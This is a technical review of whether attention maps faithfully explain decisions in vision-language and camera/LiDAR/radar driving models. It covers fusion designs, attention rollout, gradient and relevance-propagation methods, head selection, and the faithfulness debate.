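# Attention maps as explanations of decisions by multimodal and multi-sensor models

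## How multimodal models combine their inputs, and what an attention map shows

An attention map is a heat map over the input of a neural network, usually a camera image. Bright areas mark the parts the network drew on most through a mechanism called attention. Engineers often use these maps to explain the behaviour of multimodal models, which combine several kinds of input, such as images and text in a chat assistant, or camera, radar and LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) in a car. The maps are easy to produce and view, but researchers disagree about whether they explain anything.

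Porres, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models*, trained two versions of CIL++, a network that steers a simulated car using three cameras. One version was penalised during training whenever its attention strayed from masks of vehicles, pedestrians, signs and lane markings. In one scene, a pedestrian approaches and both versions brake. The penalised version's attention map picks out the objects that matter on the road, while the other version's map is close to unreadable, even though that version brakes just as well.

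Neither map shows whether its car braked because of the pedestrian. The tidy map suggests that its car did, but the penalty directly rewards attention on pedestrians, and would do so whether or not the braking depended on them. The penalty also affected driving performance. With 14 hours of training data, the car reached its destination on 79% of routes with the penalty and 41% without it. With 55 hours, the gap shrank to 73% against 70%.

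### Tokens, layers and attention weights

CIL++ contains a transformer, as do nearly all the models in this dispute. A transformer takes its input as tokens, each of which may be a piece of a word, a square patch of an image or a cell of sensor data. Each token enters as a vector, a list of numbers, and each of the transformer's successive layers revises every vector. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state.

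In each layer, tokens first take in information from one another through attention, and then a small network processes each token separately. Attention runs in several heads in parallel, each with its own learned parameters. The seven-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, a widely studied open vision-language model (VLM, a model that takes images and text and produces text), has 32 layers with 32 heads each, for a total of 1,024 heads.

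Inside a head, learned matrices turn each hidden state into three further vectors: a query, a key and a value. The product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score for that pair. With all the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the head computes

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

where d is the length of a key vector, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing with that length. The softmax works row by row, one row per query. It exponentiates each score and divides by the row's total, so that the results lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. These are the attention weights.

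For example, a row might have three scores, already divided by √d, of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. An attention map shows only these weights, but the head passes on the weighted sum of the values. If each value is simplified to a single number, and the three are 0.1, 2 and 5, their contributions are 0.07, 0.49 and 0.45, so the token with two thirds of the attention contributes least.

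Because the weights in a row must add up to 1, raising one lowers the others. In *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models*, Prasad, Ullrich and Graichen (2026) used this to alter the output of Alpamayo-R1, a driving model that writes a sentence of reasoning and then plans a path. They added a constant of up to 4 to the scores of the tokens that cover the vehicle ahead. (In the row above, adding 4 to the lowest score would raise its weight from 0.09 to 0.84.) Over 50 synthetic lane-change scenes, the largest constant moved the planned path by about 17 cm on average, and the path tended to shift toward the vehicle. Attention weights therefore affect the planned path, but the effect is modest. In a check on three scenes, changing only the random seed of the unmodified model moved the path by more than three metres.

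### Where the inputs merge

Liang, Zadeh and Morency (2022), in *Foundations & Trends in Multimodal Machine Learning*, define a modality as a way of perceiving or expressing a natural phenomenon. In their account, modalities range from raw ones, such as a camera image, to abstract ones further from any sensor, such as language. In the models this report covers, a modality is one kind of input, and fusion is the step or steps where a model merges information from more than one modality.

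In a typical VLM, a vision encoder turns image patches into vectors, and a small connector network converts these to the language model's format. According to *CAI* (2025), a study of how such models come to describe objects that are not in the image, the image tokens and text tokens then form a single sequence, image first, and enter the first layer together. Every layer uses the same formula to bring information into a word's token from image patches as from other words, so fusion happens throughout the model rather than in a separate module.

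In most of these models, a token can attend only to itself and to tokens before it. The image comes first, so its patches cannot attend to the question. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bits, Not Boxes* that, in the VLMs they study, the keys of the image tokens are therefore the same whatever the user asks. Any change in the map from one question to the next comes from the text side.

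Other models use cross-attention, in which the queries come from one modality and the keys and values from another. Liang (2024), in *Foundations of Multisensory Artificial Intelligence*, counts this among the designs that underlie many of today's multimodal models. In plain cross-attention, when the queries come from text and the keys and values from an image, each row of the attention map sums to 1 over the image alone, so the image receives the full weight even if it is irrelevant to the answer. In a single mixed sequence, image patches and words share that total.

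Driving models must first reconcile sensors that capture the geometry of a scene differently. A camera pixel fixes a direction, a LiDAR return fixes a point in space, and a radar return gives range and speed. According to *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025), cameras supply rich semantic context, LiDAR the precise shape of the scene, and radar reliable distance and velocity readings in bad conditions. A common way to combine them is a bird's-eye-view grid, a plan of the ground around the car in which each cell holds a vector of features. One such model, BEVFusion, encodes camera and LiDAR data separately and merges them on a shared grid. Another, RCBEVDet, gives radar its own encoder and merges the result with the camera features by cross-attention.

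After the model merges its inputs, the grid cell where a pedestrian stands has a single vector that combines colour and shape from the camera with distance from the LiDAR. A heat map over the grid can show that this cell received attention without showing which sensor provided the evidence for the pedestrian.

Engineers sort designs by when the inputs merge. In early fusion, the raw inputs merge before any separate processing, as when LiDAR depth becomes a fourth channel beside a camera's red, green and blue. In intermediate fusion, each modality has its own encoder and the resulting features merge inside the network, as in BEVFusion and RCBEVDet. In late fusion, each modality yields a separate prediction, and a rule or a small network combines them. Late fusion makes it comparatively easy to see which sensor was decisive, but it loses most of the information that only the combined inputs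 provide.

Papers use these labels inconsistently. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) classify LLaVA-1.5 as late fusion and PaliGemma, another open VLM, as early fusion. Both models run the image through a vision encoder before passing the result to the language model, so both are intermediate fusion under the usual scheme.

### From weights to a picture

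LLaVA-1.5 divides an image into a 24-by-24 grid of patches, which become 576 image tokens. For each token of its answer, each of the 1,024 attention heads assigns a weight to each patch, about 590,000 weights in all. A heat map shows only one value per patch, so whoever makes it has to choose how to reduce those weights to 576 values.

To make an attention map, researchers choose a query token (the row of the attention matrix to read), one or more layers, and the heads to include, then average the selected values. They arrange the resulting row of numbers in the original grid of image patches and enlarge it to cover the image. For CIL++, Porres and colleagues used the last layer and averaged over all heads and all rows. Mann and colleagues averaged over heads and all answer tokens, which gave one map per layer. Fu and colleagues read the row of the last prompt token, whose hidden state the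 model uses to predict the first token of its answer.

Stretching the attention grid over the image and colouring it smoothly suggests more precision than the model has. Alpamayo-R1 receives frames of 576 by 320 pixels and represents each one as a grid of 18 by 10 tokens, so each token covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels. A distant pedestrian may occupy a corner of one square and share it with a kerb and a parked car.

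The choice of layer can completely change what an attention map shows. In the VLMs that *CLAIM* (2025) examines, the last input token attends most to the image in the first two layers, but those layers contribute little to the model's understanding of the image. The models combine image and language mainly in layers 10 to 17. A map from the layer with the most visual attention would therefore miss the layers where most of this merging happens.

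Heads differ as much as layers do. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) shows three attention maps for each image: the average over all heads, the average over the 20 heads most specialised in finding visual information, and the average over the remaining heads. The first two maps highlight the object in question, but it is largely absent from the third. *WISH* (Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) selects heads separately for each word by estimating how much the word's score would fall if a head could no longer read from the image. For the word "sheep" in one caption, it keeps 71 of LLaVA-1.5's 1,024 heads.

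Their results also show why the choice of query token matters. In the caption for a picture of a woman leading a horse, the map for the "a" before "horse" already marks the horse. Someone who reads only the map for "horse" may miss this earlier step at which the model took in the evidence.

The plain average over everything, a newcomer's most natural choice, can find the right object less often than a random guess. Fu and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-8B, a recent open VLM, about objects in ordinary photographs. On 89% of the questions, the average map peaked at the top-left patch, an attention sink (a token that draws much attention but carries little information relevant to the question). The peak fell on the right object 9.7% of the time, compared with 19.3% for a patch picked at random. They then compared the attention for each question with the attention for a neutral request for a general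 description, and gave more weight to the layers where the question shifted attention most. Averaged over the models they tested, this raised the share of peaks on the right object from 22% to 72%.

Unlike that corner patch, the all-head averages in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* do find the object, so the result probably depends heavily on the model, the examples and how the map is computed. *Beyond Static Cropping* (2026) likewise concludes that no fixed set of layers and heads links words to image regions, and warns that stray peaks in a single map can be mistaken for evidence relevant to the question.

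The colour scale is also a choice, and many maps stretch the weights so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. A head with 3% of its attention on the image can then produce the same picture as a head with 90%. A heat map usually shows only how the attention spreads over the image patches, not how much of the head's attention goes to the image. Fu and colleagues compute the two separately.

A better method of producing attention maps yields maps that locate objects more accurately. But as Fu and colleagues note, locating an object is different from showing what the answer was based on. Another problem remains whichever layer is chosen. By the middle of the network, the hidden state at a patch's position contains information from other patches, so the attention weight on that position does not refer only to that patch of the image. Methods that propagate attention back through all the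 layers are meant to correct for this.

### Faithful, plausible, or both

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, which people easily confuse. A plausible explanation convinces a human reader, while a faithful one accurately reflects how the model reached its output.

A heat map can look convincing without showing what a model relied on. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) describes a network that learns to drive from recordings in which the dashboard is visible. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the human driver brakes, and the network wrongly learns to brake only when the light is on. If a heat map for this network highlighted a pedestrian, almost anyone would accept it, even though it would be false. A faithful map would highlight the dashboard light, but most viewers would mistake that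 for a bug in the plotting code.

Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are convincing but misrepresent how the model reasoned. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's real reasoning. They conclude that human opinion should play no part in tests of faithfulness, since people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing, because every explanation simplifies and a critic can always find a case where it fails. They consider it more useful to ask how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs.

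An implausible map is ambiguous too. *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020), an early study of driving networks, reports maps that miss something important, such as the need to look both ways before a right turn. The map alone cannot establish whether the network did not use the cue or used it without the map showing it.

An experiment can settle this, at least in part. Researchers can't observe a model's reasons directly, so they use proxies. The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that different proxies rest on different assumptions and may give different results. The most common proxy for heat maps is the deletion test, which removes what the map marks as important and measures how much the output changes. Fu and colleagues replace cells of the image with grey or blurred pixels, in the order the map ranks them, and track the probability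 of the model's original answer. The faster it falls, the better the map scores. An insertion test starts from a grey or blurred image, restores the highest-ranking cells first, and measures how quickly the original answer returns.

A deletion test needs a control, because hiding any part of an image does some harm to accuracy. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) includes one in its test of a VLM that answers 83.8% of questions correctly on V\* Bench, a benchmark about small details in large images. Masking the regions with the most attention cut accuracy by 47.3 points, while masking the same number of random regions cut it by 6.1. This is a strong result for the map, but V\* Bench favours it because each question depends on a small target, so any map that finds the target will pass the test.

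How an input is removed also matters. The model may never have seen a grey square in training, and its answer may change for that reason alone. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) instead erase an object from the camera frames with an image-editing model that also removes its shadow and reflections. They discard cases where a trace remains, such as the red glare of a taillight after the car has been erased.

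Deletion tests whether a region is necessary, meaning that the answer fails without it, while insertion tests whether it is sufficient, meaning that the model can give the answer from that region alone. *AnswerMap* (2026) maps sufficiency by cutting the image into strips and showing the model one strip at a time. It argues against deletion because a region scores nothing if the model can still answer from the rest of the image. Attention weights guarantee neither necessity nor sufficiency. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) finds that many image tokens with high attention are not necessary for passing information from the image to the text.

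This problem is worse with several sensors. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that heat maps rest on the assumption that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another. If a pedestrian is erased from the camera image, a car with LiDAR may still brake, because the LiDAR also detects the pedestrian. The deletion test would then suggest that the camera pixels did not matter, even though they would have been enough on their own to make the car brake.

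Researchers take four positions on what the highlight on the pedestrian means. Some hold that attention explains the decision, provided that one traces it through the whole model instead of reading it from a single layer. Critics reply that attention weights do not explain decisions, since a weight measures how much the model read a token, not how much the token affected the output. Others say that an explanation of a fused decision must show how the inputs worked together, which a map of any single input cannot do. A fourth group prefers explanations in words, such as "a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk, so I will slow down", which the driving models in Manalu and colleagues' study can write.

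## The case that attention explains, if it is traced through the whole model

The argument for attention starts from how a transformer is built, and it runs in three steps:

1. Attention is the only operation in a transformer that moves information from one token to another.
2. A VLM computes each word of its answer from the hidden state of a text token, so whatever the answer owes to the image must have reached that token through attention.
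3. A calculation that follows attention correctly, from the answer back to the image, therefore recovers the route that the evidence took.

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) call attention heads "the only components where tokens interact" in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*. The small network in each layer works on one token at a time. Given this architecture, the answer could not vary with the picture if text tokens were blocked from attending to image tokens in every layer.

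Attention doesn't account for all the mixing of information in some fused models. BEVFusion, for example, merges its camera and LiDAR grids by convolution, which blends neighbouring cells without any attention weights. In a VLM, image patches also exchange information inside the vision encoder before the language model receives them, so a trace must continue back through the encoder to reach the pixels. The encoder is usually a transformer too, so the same argument covers it.

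Attention is hard to trace correctly because evidence can pass through several tokens before reaching the answer, most heads may be irrelevant to the word in question, and an attention weight alone does not show what content was passed along. Researchers have addressed these problems one after another, and each solution moves further from the simple heat map.

### Attention rollout

Suppose the word "pedestrian" in a question takes in information from an image patch in layer 5, and the last token takes it from that word in layer 12. The last token's weights in layer 12 then point to a word and not to the image. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to recover such indirect routes. Rollout counts every path through the layers, which supports the claim that tracing recovers the route, but it assumes the rest of the case for attention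 as an explanation.

Rollout treats each attention weight as the proportion of information that passes along one link. The strength of a path is the product of its links, and the total from one token to another is the sum over all paths between them. One correction is necessary. A transformer layer adds its output to the vector that came in, through what engineers call a residual connection, so each token keeps much of what it already had. Abnar and Zuidema represent this by averaging each layer's attention matrix A with the identity matrix I, in which every token reads only from itself:

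Â = 0.5A + 0.5I

They average over the heads first, and then multiply the corrected matrices of successive layers together.

Two tokens and two layers are enough to show the effect. Each row below belongs to the token that reads, and each column to the token it reads from:

A₁ = [[0.8, 0.2], [0.4, 0.6]]  A₂ = [[0.5, 0.5], [0.1, 0.9]]

In the last layer, token 2 reads from token 1 with a weight of only 0.1. Averaging with the identity gives

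Â₁ = [[0.9, 0.1], [0.2, 0.8]]  Â₂ = [[0.75, 0.25], [0.05, 0.95]]

Information from token 1 can now reach token 2 in two ways. It can arrive in the second layer, which contributes 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, or it can arrive in the first layer and be carried through the second, which contributes 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19. The total is 0.235, more than twice the weight in the last layer. Most of it arrives in the first layer, which a last-layer map cannot show.

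The half-and-half average assumes that a token keeps exactly half of what it had at each layer. Nothing in a trained model guarantees this, and the true share can differ from layer to layer. Without the identity matrix, the same calculation gives 0.44.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small six-layer transformer they had trained to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the right answer depends on "key". They replaced each word in turn with a placeholder, measured how the probability of the correct answer changed, and checked whether attention ranked the words in the same order. Across 2,000 examples, raw attention in the last layer had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the measured effects, and rollout had 0.71.

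That is a large improvement, but raw attention in the first layer had already reached 0.69. In that layer, each position still holds little besides its own word, so attention to a position is mostly attention to that word. Rollout mainly fixed a problem that readers could have avoided by using the first layer's raw attention. Neither method did well on a larger pretrained model that classified the sentiment of sentences. In that model's last layer, the correlation with a gradient-based measure of importance was 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

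Abnar and Zuidema accepted that equating attention with explanation is wrong, as critics had argued in 2019, and warned that rollout rests on many simplifications. Every token in their model could attend to every other. They warned that when tokens cannot attend to later tokens, the earliest ones collect more attention simply because more tokens can attend to them, and rollout compounds this layer by layer. This matters for VLMs because, in most of them, the earliest tokens include the first patches of the image.

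Rollout also does not use the model's output, so it produces the same map whether the question is why a car braked or why it did not swerve. It cannot separate evidence for a decision from evidence against it.

### Tracing relevance between two modalities

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, bring the output in through gradients. The gradient of an output score with respect to an attention weight measures how much the score would change if that weight rose slightly. They multiply each weight by its gradient, replace negative results with zero, and average over the heads:

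Ā = mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺

Here ∇A holds the gradients, ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry, and ⁺ sets negative entries to zero. Suppose one head in a driving model puts 0.6 of its attention on a patch of sky and 0.3 on a pedestrian, and the gradients of the braking score with respect to these weights are −0.5 and 2. The products are −0.3 and 0.6, so the sky disappears from the map and the pedestrian stays. The same step removes anything that counted against braking, such as a green light, although the decision may have depended on it.

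Their method also supports the second step of the argument, that image evidence arrives through attention, in models where the route is harder to trace. These models keep text and images in separate streams that exchange information through cross-attention. Explanation methods at the time traced attention only within a single stream, so they missed the cross-attention that carried image evidence into the text.

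Chefer and colleagues keep four tables of relevance: text to text, image to image, text to image and image to text. Before the first layer, each token is relevant only to itself. The two within-modality tables therefore start as identity matrices, and the two cross-modality tables start at zero. Each layer then adds to them. When the tokens of one modality, s, attend to one another, the updates are

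Rˢˢ ← Rˢˢ + Ā Rˢˢ

Rˢᵠ ← Rˢᵠ + Ā Rˢᵠ

where q is the other modality. The second update covers indirect evidence: if one word reads from another that has already taken in part of the image, the first word now holds some of that image information too.

When the tokens of s read from those of q by cross-attention, the updates are

Rˢᵠ ← Rˢᵠ + (R̄ˢˢ)ᵀ Ā R̄ᵠᵠ

Rˢˢ ← Rˢˢ + Ā Rᵠˢ

The bar marks a rescaled table, in which the contributions to a token from other tokens of its own modality count as much in total as the token itself. An image region may already contain information from its neighbours, and a word from other words, so multiplying by these tables on both sides accounts for the mixing within each modality before information passed between modalities. The last update accounts for information from the text that entered the image stream and now returns to the text. Chefer and colleagues draw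 the heat map from one row of the text-to-image table, the one for the token from which the model computes its answer.

They tested the method on 10,000 examples of visual question answering with LXMERT, a two-stream model. Accuracy held up well when they removed more than 80% of the image tokens, starting with the least relevant, but fell steeply when they started with the most relevant. It never reached zero, even with the whole image removed, because the model could answer some questions from the text alone. The image map can therefore accurately show which parts of the image mattered and still leave out much of what produced the answer.

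Today's VLMs mostly place image and text in one sequence, so they need only the first update rule. They are also much deeper. *GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) reports that the 2021 method can produce fragmented, noisy maps in such models. Shen's version keeps the product of attention and gradient but weights some heads and layers more than others. Layers with larger gradients get more weight, and so do later layers. The preference for later layers is fixed in advance and fits poorly with the finding in *CLAIM* that VLMs merge image and language mainly in layers 10 to 17, though strong gradients in an earlier layer can override it. Shen also combines the maps for all the words of an answer, since a map for one word may miss evidence that mattered for another.

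### Passing relevance through the softmax and the values

The gradient accounts for the values indirectly, because the effect of raising an attention weight depends on the value it multiplies. But Chefer and colleagues' method reduces each pair of tokens to a single number, so it cannot separate the different kinds of information held at one position. A patch's hidden state may hold both the colour of a coat and the position of a kerb, and the method does not show which of them the next layer used.

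Layer-wise relevance propagation works on the individual numbers inside the hidden states. *Playing the network backward* (2026) describes it as redistributing the output score backwards, layer by layer. Each unit divides its share of the score, called its relevance, among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed. The total stays the same from layer to layer, apart from a share that the model's constant terms and some numerical safeguards absorb.

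Attention does not fit this scheme easily because a head multiplies weights by values, and both depend on the input. Earlier rules for transformers hold the weights fixed and send all the relevance through the values. This identifies the content a head copied, but not what made the head attend to that position. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), some early versions also did not pass relevance through the small networks between the attention steps.

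In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) send relevance back through both the attention weights and the values. According to *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), the rule first divides the relevance of a head's output between the two, then passes the weights' share back through the softmax to the attention scores, and from there to the queries and keys.

The three-token row from the previous section shows why the softmax matters. Its scores were 2, 1 and 0, its weights 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and its values 0.1, 2 and 5, so the tokens contributed 0.07, 0.49 and 0.45 to an output of about 1. Suppose that this output carries a relevance of 1. AttnLRP gives half of each token's share to its value and half to its weight, so the three weights receive about 0.03, 0.24 and 0.22. The softmax rule then assigns each score zᵢ the relevance

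R(zᵢ) = zᵢ × (R(aᵢ) − aᵢ × ΣR(a))

where aᵢ is the token's weight and ΣR(a) is the relevance of all the weights together, here 0.5. The second score gets 1 × (0.24 − 0.24 × 0.5), or 0.12. The first gets 2 × (0.03 − 0.67 × 0.5), or about −0.6. The token with two thirds of the attention has a score with negative relevance, because its high score takes attention away from tokens that contribute more. A map of the weights would have shown it as the brightest spot.

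Oddly, the third token's score receives no relevance, because the rule multiplies by the score, which is 0. The token still receives relevance through its value, but the example shows that even a careful rule for dividing relevance depends on conventions that the model does not determine.

Achtibat and colleagues report that AttnLRP was more faithful than the alternatives on Llama 2, Mixtral 8x7b, Flan-T5 and vision transformers. None of these models takes images and text together, but *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses AttnLRP's rules to score the tokens of multimodal language models. *Revisiting LRP* argues that such methods ignore positional encoding, the signal that gives a transformer each token's place in a sentence or image, and so fail to conserve total relevance. This could matter for a driving model, where a pedestrian's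 position can be as important as their appearance.

### Heads that locate objects

Some researchers look for the few heads that carry visual evidence instead of following relevance through every head. Kang and colleagues searched ten VLMs for heads that mark the object a phrase refers to. They used 1,000 image-phrase pairs and examined each head's attention from the last text token to the image, excluding heads in the first two layers.

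They applied two criteria. A head had to place enough of its total attention on the image, at least 24% on average in the smaller LLaVA-1.5. Its attention also had to be compact. To measure this, they marked every patch with above-average attention, grouped adjacent marked patches into clusters, and computed the entropy of the cluster sizes:

H = −Σ P(Cᵢ) log P(Cᵢ)

where P(Cᵢ) is cluster i's share of the marked patches. A single cluster has an entropy of 0, two equal clusters have about 0.69, and scattered specks have much more. For each pair, Kang and colleagues noted the ten heads with the lowest entropy, and then ranked the heads by how often they made that list. The procedure never uses the true outline of an object.

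The top-ranked heads still located the objects. Using only three heads, the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 drew an acceptable box around the right object for 87.2% of the phrases in one standard test. Shikra, a model of the same size trained to output boxes, reached 87.8%. Choosing three heads separately for each image, by the same two criteria, gave only 67.4%. A head that forms compact clusters in many images is probably doing so systematically, not by accident as it might in a single image.

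This result counters the complaint that attention in VLMs is noise. It does not yet show that tracing attention reveals how information reaches the answer, because Kang and colleagues measured where the heads attended, not whether the model's answers depended on them. In one failure case, the phrase was "third from right" in a row of bananas, and the head's attention covered both the third and the fourth. They think this helps explain the model's error. That is plausible, but a head can hold information about an object that the rest of the model never uses.

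### Heads that affect the answer

WISH, Wahba and colleagues' head-selection method, chooses heads by their estimated effect on the output. It is based on attention knockout, which sets a head's attention scores for certain tokens to minus infinity. Those tokens then get zero attention weight, and the softmax shares the freed attention among the remaining tokens. If an output word's score falls as a result, the head was supplying something that favoured that word.

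Wahba and colleagues use the logit lens to measure the effect at the head's own layer. The model's final step turns a hidden state into a score for every word in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies that step to a hidden state from an earlier layer, and the score it gives a word is that word's layer logit.

Running a separate knockout for each of 1,024 heads and every word would be slow, so WISH estimates the fall from gradients. For a set R of blocked tokens, the estimate is

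Δ(R) ≈ Σ Aⱼ(Gⱼ − Ḡ) / (1 − Σ Aⱼ)

with both sums over the tokens in R. Aⱼ is the attention weight on token j, Gⱼ is the gradient of the word's layer logit with respect to that weight, and Ḡ is the average gradient over all the tokens, weighted by attention. Subtracting Ḡ reflects the fact that blocked attention goes elsewhere, so a token matters only if it does more for the word than the average token would. The denominator accounts for the rescaling of the remaining weights.

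The three-token row can serve as an example here too, if we treat its output as the word's score. The gradients are then the values, 0.1, 2 and 5, and their weighted average is about 1. Blocking the third token gives 0.09 × (5 − 1) / 0.91, a fall of 0.4. Blocking the first, which received the most attention, gives 0.67 × (0.1 − 1) / 0.33, or about −1.8, so the score rises from 1 to 2.8. The estimate is exact in this toy case. In the six VLMs that Wahba and colleagues studied, the median rank correlation between estimated and measured falls was at least 0.999.

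For each word, WISH adds up each head's positive contributions from image tokens, ranks the heads by this total, and keeps those before the point where the scores level off. For "sheep", it kept 71 of LLaVA-1.5's 1,024 heads. The number varies from word to word, whereas Kang and colleagues use a fixed three heads.

Wahba and colleagues then blocked the selected heads from the whole image at once and measured the word's final log-probability. For object words in captions of photographs from two collections, it fell by 0.21 to 0.88 nats on PASCAL VOC and by 0.53 to 1.75 nats on COCO, across six models. The smallest fall left the word with 81% of its original probability, and the largest left it with 17%. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen heads changed the log-probability by at most 0.04 nats.

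They also selected heads by other criteria, including two that used the true outlines of the objects. One was how much of the head's attention fell inside the outline, and the other was how well its gradients fitted the outline. On average, these heads had at most 37% of the effect of those selected with WISH. The heads whose maps best matched the object were therefore not the ones that most affected the word, which is a problem for judging attention maps by how neatly they cover the object.

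The knockout blocks attention only at the position where the model predicts the word. Earlier words may already carry information from the image and can still pass it on, so a fall of only 0.21 nats does not mean that the image contributed little. Wahba and colleagues found signs of this in articles and other small words that introduce a noun. Hiding the region marked for such a word lowered the probability of its own noun more than hiding the regions marked for other small words did. Rollout was meant to account for these indirect paths, but WISH leaves the problem unsolved.

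Wahba and colleagues tested the maps by hiding parts of the image (deletion) or restoring them (insertion). WISH was better than two recent word-level methods, TAM and DEX-AR, in 40 of 48 comparisons, which covered six models, four datasets, and both tests. Of the eight exceptions, four were on ImageNet, where the task was to explain a single class name for a picture with one main object, and the other four involved one model, GLM-4.6V. Much of the advantage came from selecting heads. On PASCAL VOC, the average deletion score was 2.21 with the selected heads, 1.76 with every head that had a positive score, and 1.05 with a random selection.

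### Building the route into the model

A developer can also design a model so that some of the evidence passes through a dedicated attention module. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* does this with DLR, a system built on the open model Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. DLR writes a short statement of what it needs to check in the image. A separate module, the visual grounder, uses the hidden state of that statement to gather matching information from the image through cross-attention. It returns 32 vectors, which DLR inserts into its sequence before it continues reasoning. The heat map comes from the grounder's cross-attention, so users don't have to search a thousand heads for the relevant ones.

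This system's accuracy on V\* Bench fell far more when the researchers masked the regions with the most attention than when they masked random ones, so those regions were clearly necessary for many answers. It is less certain that the language model got the evidence through the grounder, because it also receives the image in the ordinary way. The same base model scores 79.6% without a grounder, so most of these questions do not require one. Masking part of the image removes it from both routes, so the drop cannot be attributed to either route alone. Blocking only the grounder's attention to those regions, while leaving the image intact, would separate the effects of the two routes.

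Training also shaped the map. During reinforcement learning, DLR received a small reward when its final answer was correct and the grounder's attention resembled a map from SigLIP, a separate image-and-text model. This reward raises the same doubt as the attention penalty that Porres and colleagues used for their driving network. The masking test is stronger evidence than the map's appearance because it measures how masking changes the answers. But it shows only that SigLIP and the grounder together can find the small object that the question asks about.

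### What defenders of attention concede

Hardly any of these researchers defend the raw attention map averaged over heads and layers. Kang and colleagues found such averages too noisy to locate objects. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Multimodal LLMs via Intra-Modal Token Interactions*, scored maps for the captions of a small VLM, Qwen2-VL-2B, by how much they overlapped the named objects, with 100 as a perfect match. Raw attention scored 8.2 and rollout 5.7, so tracing through all the layers by the simplest rule made the map worse, which is consistent with the warning about models with backward-only attention. AttnLRP scored 9.9, and Grad-CAM, an older gradient method, 21.2. These scores measure only location, and a map could score poorly while marking what the model really used, but they do show that tracing doesn't always improve a map.

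Hutchinson, Mehdaoui and Madhyastha dissented in July 2026 in *Attention-Guided Saliency Maps for Interpreting Visualization Literacy in VLMs*. They pooled attention over all heads and layers to explain how VLMs read charts, and reported that a deletion test supported the resulting maps. Charts may suit the method better than photographs do. A pooled map can also pass a deletion test and still miss much of the evidence. When Wahba and colleagues explained object words from Qwen3-VL on PASCAL VOC, their plain attention map scored 1.19 on deletion, against 1.99 for WISH.

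WISH gets that result by replacing the usual attention map with a map of gradients from selected heads. Attention weights help select the heads but do not appear in the map.

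## The case that attention weights do not explain decisions

Wahba and colleagues' heat maps contain no attention weights, which is close to what critics of attention-based explanations have recommended since 2019. These critics first made their case about small text classifiers. Those networks are long out of date, but much of the argument also applies to VLMs and driving models.

### The dispute over text classifiers

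Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly studied bidirectional LSTMs, networks that process a text one word at a time in both directions. Such a network gives every word a hidden state, and a single attention layer takes a weighted average of these states. The network uses that average to predict, for example, whether a film review is positive. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the attention weights explain the prediction, they should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and moving the attention to other words should change the prediction.

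Neither expectation held up well. On IMDB film reviews, the rank correlation between weights and gradients averaged 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The correlation between weights and the effect of leaving out each word was about 0.3. For posts about hockey and baseball, both correlations were around 0.1. Jain and Wallace then froze the hidden states and shuffled the weights 100 times for each text. Many predictions barely changed, even when one word had received a large share of the attention.

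"Attention is not Explanation" also reports a search for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the network's own but changed the output by no more than 0.01. For one scathing review, the network attended most to "waste" and gave a score of 0.01, on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). The search found weights concentrated on "was" that left the score at 0.01.

It is easy to see how this can happen. The final layer turns the weighted average into a single score, so each word's hidden state comes down to one number, s, and the score (apart from a constant) is

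α₁s₁ + α₂s₂ + … + αₙsₙ

where the αs are the attention weights. Any other weights that give the same total give the same prediction. Suppose three words have scores of −4, −4 and −2. Weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give −3.8, and so do weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, although the two maps highlight different words. An average IMDB review has 179 words, which leaves a great deal of room for such alternatives.

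In some cases, moving the attention did change the prediction. This happened when the network predicted from hospital notes that a patient had diabetes, probably because a few words provided most of the evidence.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested only whether attention weights rank hidden states by their effect on the output, which is an easier test than whether the weights lead back to the original words. They set one weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. Zeroing the highest weight usually had more effect than zeroing a random one. But for 84% to 90% of documents, in networks that attend to a document's sentences, neither change altered the predicted class.

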